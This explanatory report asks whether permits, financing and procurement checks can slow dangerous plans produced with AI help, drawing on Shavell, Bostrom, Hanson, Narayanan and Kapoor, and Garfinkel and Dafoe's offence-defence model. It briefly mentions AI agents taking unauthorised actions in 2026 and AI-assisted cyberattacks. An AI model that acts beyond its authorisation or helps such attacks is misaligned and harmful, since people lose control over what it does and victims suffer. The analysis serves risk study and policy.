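# Dangerous AI-generated plans that need no permits, capital or procurement

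## Which projects need approval before they start

Most large projects need someone's approval before they start. A company that wants to build a chemical plant needs permits from public authorities, money from lenders or investors, and equipment from suppliers who want a signed contract first. Approval friction is the delay or refusal a plan can face when it needs permits, financing or procurement.

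Some people count on this friction as a safeguard against dangerous plans from AI systems. An advice-only AI system outputs plans, designs or answers and takes no action itself. A harmful plan from such a system has no effect until an implementer, the person or organisation that carries it out, acts on it. The implementer then has to deal with planning officers, banks and purchasing departments, any of whom may question the plan or refuse. If that is right, society already has a check on dangerous plans that doesn't require anyone to control the AI system itself, for instance by limiting it to certain fields of knowledge.

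Institutions examine some kinds of project for years and others not at all, so it is wrong to assume that they examine whatever people set out to do. A plan can be dangerous even if nobody examines projects of its kind.

### Permits, financing and procurement

Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, define a permit as legal authorisation, on specific conditions, for an otherwise prohibited activity. A public authority reviews an application, which often includes drawings, forecasts and site studies, and can issue a legally binding refusal. Such requirements extend beyond construction. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, points out that distributing drugs across American state lines and practising law or medicine also require official permission.

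Lenders and investors mainly want to know whether they will get their money back. They review the business plan, accounts, collateral and, for a big project, the permits. If one refuses, the applicant can try another, and someone who pays out of savings doesn't need a lender.

In procurement, the buyer's organisation and the supplier can each examine a purchase. Within the organisation, a purchasing office or budget holder approves spending above a certain sum. They see a specification and a price, and can refuse because the item costs too much or nobody needs it. The supplier can also decline the order, and for some controlled goods must find out who the customer is and what they want the goods for. A private person buying ordinary goods has no purchasing office, and the seller sees little more than a payment and a delivery address.

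### A power station and a laptop

A private company building a power station on a US site with some wetland will usually need local planning consent and, if the plant burns fuel, an air-pollution permit. It also needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put fill into the wetland. Bagley explains that this one fairly minor permit can subject an otherwise private project to federal requirements: a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), another of effects on historic sites, and a consultation with wildlife officials if the work may affect an endangered species. The state must also certify the effect on water quality, and has wide discretion to refuse.

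NEPA applies when a project uses federal land or water, needs federal approval or, in many cases, spends federal money. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow, 2025) describes three levels of NEPA review. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that agencies do not expect to do significant environmental harm. An environmental assessment is a shorter study used when the effects are uncertain. An environmental impact statement is the full study, with alternatives and public comment, and agencies mostly reserve it for the largest projects.

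The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA, published the official durations in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For statements that agencies finished in 2024, the median time from the first public notice to the final document was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. About 41% took two years or less. A few statements take far longer (15 of the 1,903 since 2010 took between 13 and 14 years), which pulls the average above the median. Liscow gives an average of more than four years. The agency typically issues its formal decision 2.8 months after the final statement. Opponents may then sue, and even a lawsuit that fails on every point lasts a median of 18 months before any appeal. Meanwhile, the company negotiates with its lenders and turbine makers and waits for a grid connection, which takes roughly two and a half years according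 to figures that Adelman and colleagues cite.

The rules that affect these durations keep changing. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for full statements. In January 2026, the White House finished rescinding the regulations under which agencies had applied NEPA, according to the Associated Press' *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency proposed deadlines, page limits and more exclusions in June; Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, found no evidence by late November that the agency had finalized the proposal. EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, a White House release, claims 195 newly adopted categorical exclusions and emergency procedures that can clear some energy and mining projects in under 28 days. Many Democrats also want faster permits, though they dispute the means,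 so approval delays may do less to slow dangerous plans in the future.

It is also unclear how much of the waiting comes from permits. Bagley concludes that federal permitting is a substantial drag on infrastructure, but that the available studies allow no reliable estimate of its size. Adelman and colleagues think that environmental law is rarely the limiting factor, and blame funding gaps, engineering changes, thin staffing and local opposition. More important for this report, a longer wait does not mean a closer examination. Adelman and colleagues cite federal permits to drill oil and gas wells, which took an average of 228 days in 2012. The Anchorage office averaged 37 days, while offices in Wyoming and Montana took more than 300 under the same legal standard. The inspector general attributed the difference to staffing, data management and weak oversight.

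NEPA review, the best-known of these procedures, also carries no power to refuse. In a May 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape*, 2026). An agency must study the harm but may then approve the project anyway. A checkpoint is a point before the act at which someone other than the planner can examine all or part of a plan and refuse it, so a procedure that only causes delay is not a checkpoint. The power station's checkpoints are the wetland permit, the state's water certificate, the planning consent and the loan. The environmental review informs and slows some of those decisions.

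A plan that one person can carry out on a laptop in an afternoon may need no approval at all. For example, someone asks an advice-only system for a way to cheat a few hundred strangers, gets a scheme, some text and a short program, and sends everything out by evening. He already owns the laptop and pays for the connection, so he needs no loan and buys nothing. He also needs no licence to write a program or send a message. The companies that carry his messages may filter some of them, but only after the plan is under way, and officials will probably first learn of it from a victim.

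### Specific and general permits

Many projects fall between the power station and the laptop. The law requires approval for them, but the applicant has to do almost nothing to get it. *The Permit Power Revisited* (2014), by the American law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl, distinguishes specific permits from general ones. For a specific permit, an agency studies one applicant's proposal and decides based on its facts. With a general permit, the agency approves a class of activity in advance, and anyone whose activity fits the description may go ahead with little or no further contact.

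The Army Corps issues about 60,000 wetland permits a year, and Adelman and colleagues report that roughly 97% of them are general rather than project-specific. In 2016 the nationwide general permits that still needed the Corps' approval took 40 days on average. Project-specific permits took 217 days from the public notice, and perhaps two to three years including the preparation before it. Many general permits require neither an application nor prior approval, so work can lawfully begin before any official has looked at it. Between 2012 and 2015 this was true of 31,000 of the roughly 63,000 actions the Corps authorised each year.

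Environmental review works the same way. The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that about 99% of NEPA reviews take one of the two lighter forms. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka, 2026) reports that categorical exclusions cover 91% of energy-related federal actions, and that larger solar projects are more likely than small ones to get a closer review. This reflects a threshold, meaning a size, quantity or sum below which a checkpoint does not apply. Thresholds also give developers a reason to split a project into pieces that each stay below the limit. They make sense where damage grows with acreage or tonnage, since officials can then spend their time on the few projects that could do the most harm. They are a poor guide to plans whose damage depends little on physical size.

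### Why some acts need leave and others only risk punishment

The standard economic account of this choice is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. It compares two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Under liability, people act as they see fit and pay for the harm afterwards. Under regulation, an authority constrains them beforehand, most strictly by requiring prior approval.

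Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between controlling an activity in advance and holding people liable for harm afterward. Liability is better when the person acting understands the risk better than any official could. It also costs less to administer, because courts deal only with cases in which something went wrong, while an authority that checks everybody spends money on the harmless majority. But liability works less well when the wrongdoer may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued. Shavell thought that actual law broadly fits this scheme, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and placing serious hazards to health or the environment under direct control.

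Punishment afterwards is unreliable because some wrongdoers cannot pay. Shavell (2005) uses the lawyers' term "judgment-proof" for people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the person's assets. Someone who can pay in full expects to pay *pH*, the expected harm to others, so they have reason to go ahead only if the activity is worth more than that. Someone with *A* smaller than *H* expects to pay only *pA*.

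If an activity has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 million of damage and the person doing it owns $50,000, the expected harm is $100,000 but his expected payment is $500. He will go ahead for a gain of $1,000, and he will not spend $5,000 on a precaution that would eliminate the risk. If only one wrongdoer in five is sued, the expected payment drops to $100.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell assumes that regulators know too little about individual risks to set the right level of care, and concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

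The four considerations conflict in the case of the man with the laptop. He probably cannot pay for the harm he does and may never be found, which are both reasons to check him first. But no authority knows what he intends, and to find out it would have to examine millions of people who are writing programs and sending messages for ordinary reasons. Lawmakers have mostly given more weight to these problems of knowledge and cost, so the law does not step in until he has acted. Shavell was writing about accidents, though, and deliberate fraud is a crime. Prison can deter a man who has no assets to pay damages, but only if he can be caught and cares about that beforehand.

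### The checkpoint test

Four questions show how much approval friction a given plan would meet:

1. Is there a checkpoint before the act?
2. Is it mandatory?
3. Does the person who operates it see the purpose of the plan?
4. At what threshold does it begin?

The power station does well on most of these questions. It must pass several checkpoints, and these can be enforced because nobody can hide a half-built power station from an inspector. A rule against an act that leaves no visible trace is mandatory only on paper, since only honest people will comply. Even a small job can require a wetland permit, though larger jobs get closer scrutiny. The afternoon's work on a laptop doesn't pass through any checkpoint, so the other three questions don't apply. Most of the difficult cases lie in between. The check may be voluntary, apply only above a certain quantity, or fall to a supplier who sees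 one component and doesn't know what it is for.

Even for big projects, few approvals test whether the applicant is lying about the aim, although explosives licences and export controls do so to some extent. Legislators created permits chiefly to protect safety and the environment; lenders check projects to protect their credit, and purchasing offices to protect a budget. An environmental impact statement describes what a plant may do to rivers and birds, on the assumption that the applicant wants to run a plant. A slow public procedure does, however, give outsiders a chance to spot problems that the forms don't cover. Permit decisions are public and reasoned, as Adelman and colleagues describe them, often with time for comment, so a neighbour, a journalist or a rival firm may notice something wrong. A patient applicant with clean accounts and a plausible story could still get approval.

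## The argument that cheap plans escape every approval

A man who cheats a few hundred strangers from his laptop never meets a checkpoint. Some people conclude from cases like his that approval friction cannot serve as a general safeguard against dangerous plans. At full strength, their argument goes like this:

1. Approval friction attaches to land, large sums of money and regulated goods.
2. Some harmful plans need none of these.
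3. Most people could not carry out such plans because they lacked the expertise, and AI systems now supply it.
4. With neither approvals nor years of study in the way, the time from idea to act can shrink to days or hours.
5. If millions of people are able to act, sooner or later at least one of them will.

If this is right, approval requirements may keep slowing the construction of power stations but do nothing to hinder plans that need no permits or outside funding. They also wouldn't give any warning of those plans, because the officials and lenders who might have noticed something odd would never see an application.

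The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early version of the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put new kinds of abuse within reach of individuals, because they would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials. In 2000, though, that knowledge took years to acquire. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, quotes Joy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and adds that a malicious but otherwise average person can now get the intelligence he lacks from AI. A system that can act online can even carry out the plan itself, without a human, as AI agents showed in 2026 by taking actions that nobody had authorised.

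### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments can guard these materials, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had made nuclear bombs easy to build. In his story, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

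In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but he can only persuade his colleagues to stop publishing by telling them why, which spreads the secret further. If the government bans nuclear physics, physicists will wonder why, some will work it out, and scientists abroad will make the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials doesn't work much better. No civilisation can do without metal, and although a state could ban glass and seize batteries, people would hide some first. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens.

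Building this bomb requires no one's approval. Shops sell window panes without asking what they are for, and if they did ask, the bomber could give the same answer as any other customer.

Bostrom uses the story to introduce a more general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now:

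- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
- There is no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

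The apocalyptic residual is a problem for any system that relies on punishment, because even the certainty of prison won't deter someone who doesn't care what happens to him. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number needed for a catastrophe could be anything from one to many thousands, depending on the technology.

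Bostrom says it is enough for the hypothesis if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or extreme harm moderately easy. It does not require that one person can end civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use the year to make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. In the original story, each bomber destroys one city, so devastating civilisation takes hundreds of bombers, but they don't have to coordinate or even know of each other.

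Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, in the extreme case with a monitoring device around everybody's neck. He leaves open whether that would be desirable overall.

### Hanson's doubt about the trend

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, responded to Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, before the paper appeared in a journal. Hanson mainly criticizes people other than Bostrom, who say that technology is already making the world more vulnerable by letting smaller groups do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He said he had not yet seen anyone present a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

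Hanson quotes Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg in support. Kelly, who writes about technology, claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, examined an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

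This is a serious objection, but it doesn't cover everything on Hanson's list. Kelly's and Sandberg's observations are about killing, not how much money one person can steal or how many computers he can disable, so we have no data series for hacking or finance. A reader also replied under the post that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. That point applies better to software than to warheads, because anyone who copies a program avoids nearly all the cost of writing it.

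Bostrom's published paper doesn't contain the kind of data series Hanson wanted. It doesn't strictly need one, because the hypothesis is about some level of technology that may still be far off. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) explains why the past can't settle the matter. Admiral William Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, yet he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. The idea that two inert lumps of material could destroy a city seems absurd without the relevant physics, and we may be unable to see other dangers for the same reason. Nielsen calls the rival view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if governance stays as weak as it is. He complains that many technology enthusiasts take this view for granted.

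Nielsen admits that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. That protects it from Hanson's objection, but it also means we can't use the hypothesis to determine what one person with an AI system can do this year. The argument about cheap plans is about the present, so Hanson is entitled to ask for data.

Hanson and Bostrom also differ about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview about AI risk in general, Hanson said he expects concrete signs of problems before it is too late, and that most of the effort should wait for them. Bostrom thinks the time between a discovery and its misuse could be as short as hours or days, while the surveillance system he describes would take many years to build. Hanson's post also repeats a lawyers' saying that applies here, that bad cases make bad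 law. Extreme and unlikely stories can support more governance or less, and they are hard to weigh against each other.

### Many people with a small probability each

Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out a plan, and that each of them attempts it in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one particular person doesn't try is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attempt is

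1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table gives some illustrative values. Nobody has measured *p*.

| Who is able to act | Yearly probability for each | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people | 1 in 10 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 1,000 organisations | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |
| 10 million people | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | about 1% |
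| 1,000 organisations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 63% |

The first two rows show the core of the argument. If a plan needs a large plant and a large loan, only a limited number of organisations can attempt it, and the need for approvals reduces that number further. If it needs neither, the number of actors who can attempt it may grow ten-thousandfold without anyone becoming more malicious. The other two rows show how much the danger depends on *p*. Ten million people pose little danger if each is sufficiently unlikely to act, whereas even a thousand organisations are dangerous if they have a strong reason to act.

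The same kind of calculation appears in the literature on biotechnology. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilisation survives once thousands or millions of individuals can end it, and got a median of decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates the median survival time for two cases. From 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 people each published five or more scientific articles with genetic techniques as a major keyword. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median would be 3.8 years. If such a plague cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and with the same yearly chance for each, the median would be 251 years.

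These results depend entirely on the inputs. With 180,000 people at one in a million a year, the chance of ten years without such a plague is about one in six. No such plague has happened in the last ten years, which is some reason to think that one in a million is too high, or that having published five articles doesn't make somebody able to cause one.

An attempt can fail, so let *s* be the probability that it succeeds and *H* the harm done by a success. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ᴺ, and the expected harm per year is *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the 63% in the first row falls to about 1%. If the thousand organisations in the second row succeed half the time, because they have staff and equipment, the expected number of successes is still 200 times higher among the ten million people. But if an organisation does 200 times as much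 damage when it succeeds, the expected harm is the same for both groups.

The argument needs all four factors. A large *N* doesn't matter if nobody wants to act, every attempt fails, or the damage is trivial. The probability of success depends partly on the offence–defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI may shift this balance, sometimes unpredictably.

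Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks similarly estimate risk by multiplying factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the extra volume of attacks due to AI by the baseline number of opportunities, the probability of success and the harm per successful attack, and adjusts for how the developer releases the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. The increase came from both more attacks and better ones. The paper calls its results tentative and recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions.

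### Unequal and connected actors

The formula assumes that everyone has the same *p*. If they don't, the expected number of attempts is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it depends heavily on who gains the ability. Amodei thinks that ability and motive have so far tended not to occur in the same person. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, so he has a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who would like to kill many people usually can't. Amodei worries that AI systems will give the loner a virologist's skill.

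The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 experts each have a 1 in 100 million chance of making an attempt each year, and a million untrained people would each have a 1 in 1 million chance if they knew how. We should expect one attempt every 100,000 years while only the experts can act, and one every year once the others can too. The number of people able to act grows about a thousandfold, but the expected number of attempts grows about a hundred-thousandfold. These figures are again invented, but they show why applying the experts' good record to everyone else can be misleading.

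The other assumption is that people act independently. Bostrom himself expects that one nuclear attack would give many other people the idea. If attempts come in batches of ten, with an average of one attempt a year as before, the chance of any attempt in a given year drops from 63% to about 10%, but they come ten at a time. Their outcomes can also be linked. If thousands of people get the same plan from the same AI system and the plan contains a mistake, they may all fail. But a plan that works once will probably work for the next person too, until somebody fixes the weakness it exploits.

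### How well the premises hold up

The argument is roughly right that approvals under current law slow plans involving land, money or regulated goods, although some services also need a licence. But legislators can change what needs approval. Bostrom suggests licences for amateur biology and background checks for staff in some laboratories, both of which would create new checkpoints. His hypothetical glass-and-battery bomb is so hard to control because its ingredients are everywhere, whereas many real plans depend on at least one thing that is less widely available.

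Some harmful plans, such as the laptop fraud, clearly need no approval. It is harder to show that such plans can be dangerous on a large scale. A harmful plan may need no permit and still be too hard for almost everyone, just as nobody needs a permit to write a great novel but very few people can do it.

A plan that needs no permit can still be discovered. The police may notice the preparations, or an accomplice may talk. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Amodei points out that such people are hard to catch partly because they are intelligent and capable. Someone who relies on an AI system for skill may lack Kaczynski's caution, unless he also asks for advice on how to hide and follows it.

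Nielsen now thinks that the destructive power of a technology also depends on what surrounds it. He used to think that the existence of cheap and catastrophic technologies depended only on the laws of physics and the level of technology. Fire is much less dangerous in a city that has fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends a great deal on people's immunity. A plan that would once have been devastating may therefore do little damage a decade later.

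The premise about expertise is plausible for knowledge that can be written down, but less certain for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Amodei expects AI systems to help with this too, by guiding a person through a long process and correcting mistakes, as technical support does for a customer with a faulty computer. He notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including some for state-sponsored espionage, though a state's hackers are not lone actors.

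Approval and study account for only part of the time between an idea and an act, so the claim that plans will take days or hours is weaker than it looks. The fraudster can finish by evening because his plan consists only of text, code and messages. A plan that involves building, growing or shipping something still takes as long as those steps do. Amodei himself estimates that an AI system would probably need weeks or months to walk an ordinary person through making a biological weapon. That is far less time than an environmental impact statement takes, but it is long enough for the person to give up, make a mistake or attract attention.

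The remaining claim is that somebody will act. Amodei says the best objection to his own view, which he has rarely seen raised, is that bad actors may not use what is available to them. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent men. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of careful work. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because motives can change and some terrorists are very patient. He thinks the small chances, added up over millions of people and a few years, create a serious risk of a major attack.

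Whether he is right depends on the kind of harm, because *p* and *H* are not independent. Bostrom observes that malicious hackers already act from the motives he attributes to his imaginary bombers, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon. For fraud, a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million is much too low, since wanting money is an ordinary motive. The uncertainty is in how often the fraud works and how much money it takes. For mass killing, the potential harm is enormous, and it is hard to estimate how many people would try.

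## The argument that defences and practical obstacles do the work instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect slow institutions to stop a lone actor, meaning one person or a very small group not backed by a state or large organisation. But they think that defenders can make most attacks fail or do little damage, and that many harmful plans run into practical obstacles after an AI system has written them.

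*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades, and predicts that people will stay in control of AI. Its argument about slow change seems at first to support relying on approval friction.

### Slow adoption and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and they see limits on the speed of each stage. The limits are tightest where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did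 well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, enforce caution about such tools.

Even where nobody's safety is at stake, people and firms take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it. Electricity did not noticeably raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

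The journalist Derek Thompson found this convincing for jobs but not for safety, citing cyberattacks and biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they base their claims about jobs and misuse on different reasons. They expect jobs to change slowly because firms must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Their claim about misuse depends on the offence–defence balance and on resilience, the ability of a society or system to withstand and recover from an attack. They concede that attackers can do harm without first going through "the slow process of organizational adoption".

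Given this concession, both sides can agree that the delays Kapoor and Narayanan list do not hold up a lone attacker whose plan needs no approval, such as the fraudster with his laptop. Anyone who cites *AI as Normal Technology* to show that institutions will slow such a plan is applying its argument about jobs to a question that Kapoor and Narayanan answer differently. The two sides still disagree about whether defences and practical obstacles are strong enough.

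In the formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*, Kapoor and Narayanan mainly want to lower *s*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H*, the harm if it does. If AI systems make ten times as many people capable of an attack, and each is as likely to try as before, defenders must cut *s* × *H* to a tenth of its old value to keep expected harm the same. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and incentives for software developers to use AI in defence. They stress that most of these measures would be useful whatever happens with AI.

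### What automated bug-finding showed

Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from software. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to another program and watches for crashes, which may reveal a security flaw. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead a program down each of its possible paths. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone can download them for free.

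These tools became mainly defensive, although attackers could use them too. Organisations that wanted to protect software paid for much of the tools' development, and defenders have deeper access to their own systems. A company can test its source code every night before releasing anything, while an outsider may have only the finished product. Google has since added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, these find potential security problems more effectively than the older methods.

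When worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage for a while and harmed people and businesses before defenders recovered. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think government intervention might have reduced the damage.

Attackers and defenders both now use language models to look for flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported two cases from a single week in 2026. Microsoft presented a system of AI agents that had found 16 new vulnerabilities in the networking part of Windows, four of them critical. Google's threat researchers concluded with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit an unknown flaw that bypassed two-factor authentication, the first documented case of its kind. These cases show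 that attackers benefit too, but not which side has gained more overall.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and expect much faster progress, doubts that ordinary defences will hold. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the 2025 essay, borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password and some care with strange emails will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal, but nothing you do will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The AI Futures Project thinks that mail filters and browser warnings are defences against ordinary criminals, and that a hostile superintelligent AI would be more like Mossad.

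They worry about an AI system as the enemy, not about a person who asks one for advice. A weaker form of the objection still applies to that person. If a system gives an ordinary criminal some of the skill of an intelligence service, defences built for ordinary criminals will stop him less often. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that the defender's AI system improves too, so the objection has to consider both sides improving at once.

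### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined this question with a simple model. It concerns zero days, which are flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker spends an amount of effort *A* on looking for them and the defender spends *D*, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The attacker therefore finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if *A* is larger than that. Some of these are useless because the defender has found them too. The expected number of zero days is

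min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*,

where the fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose a program has ten flaws. If each side spends one unit, the attacker finds one flaw and the defender has a nine in ten chance of missing it, so the expected number of zero days is 0.9. If each side spends five units, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender misses half of them on average, which leaves an expected 2.5. If each spends ten, the defender finds every flaw, so the attacker has none left to exploit. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a defender who stays at one unit while the attacker improves.

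| Attacker's effort | Expected zero days if the defender keeps pace | Expected zero days if the defender stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

When an attacker and a defender put equal effort into searching for flaws, the attacker does best when each side finds half of them. Up to that point, more effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. After it, more effort helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They describe the same effect for an army guarding a border, where adding soldiers to both sides helps the invader get through gaps until the defender has enough troops to close them.

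An attacker may need only one zero day to get in. He must use two units to expect to find one if the defender has used five, and all ten if the defender has used nine. A lone attacker with modest means can therefore get in until the defender has found nearly every zero day.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. They report that the basic pattern survives reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. But programmers keep introducing flaws as they write new code, and the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than they appear. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although in practice someone has to write a fix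 and every user has to install it.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defensive searching does little to hinder them. His argument holds in the model while both sides find only a small share of the flaws. It no longer holds once defenders find most of them, which automated tools might make possible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that developers will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a piece of software. They warn that the same tools could help attackers most before that point.

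This result doesn't carry over to every attack. Defenders win at high levels of effort only if they can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because some interceptors miss and it can't fill the whole sky with them. More missiles on both sides would then mean more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, pathogens and terrorism to future work, so their model gives no reason to expect defence to win eventually in those cases. Phishing attackers trick people into handing over passwords or money, so the weak points include every employee, since anyone can be fooled on a bad day, and software patches can't fix that.

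*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence, because the outcome depends largely on strategy and politics. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly agree, since they define the balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The balance between a criminal and Microsoft may differ greatly from the balance between the same criminal and a village school, even if they all use the same AI system.

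### Obstacles after the plan is finished

For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely less on the idea that attackers and defenders are equally equipped. They accept that AI may make information easier to get, but the attacker still has to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and apply tacit knowledge. They want governments to make these steps harder by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who doesn't use AI.

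A supplier who screens orders and can refuse them acts as a checkpoint. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore rely on checkpoints, but ones that cover small purchases, which planning officers and lenders don't review. These checkpoints work only if suppliers screen orders and the attacker can't easily buy elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI widely, partly through openly released models, because they think many independent defenders are more resilient than a few central ones. The AI Futures Project also doubts this, and asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Decentralisation can remove a single point of failure, but also the intermediaries, such as banks, that could have refused to help an attacker.

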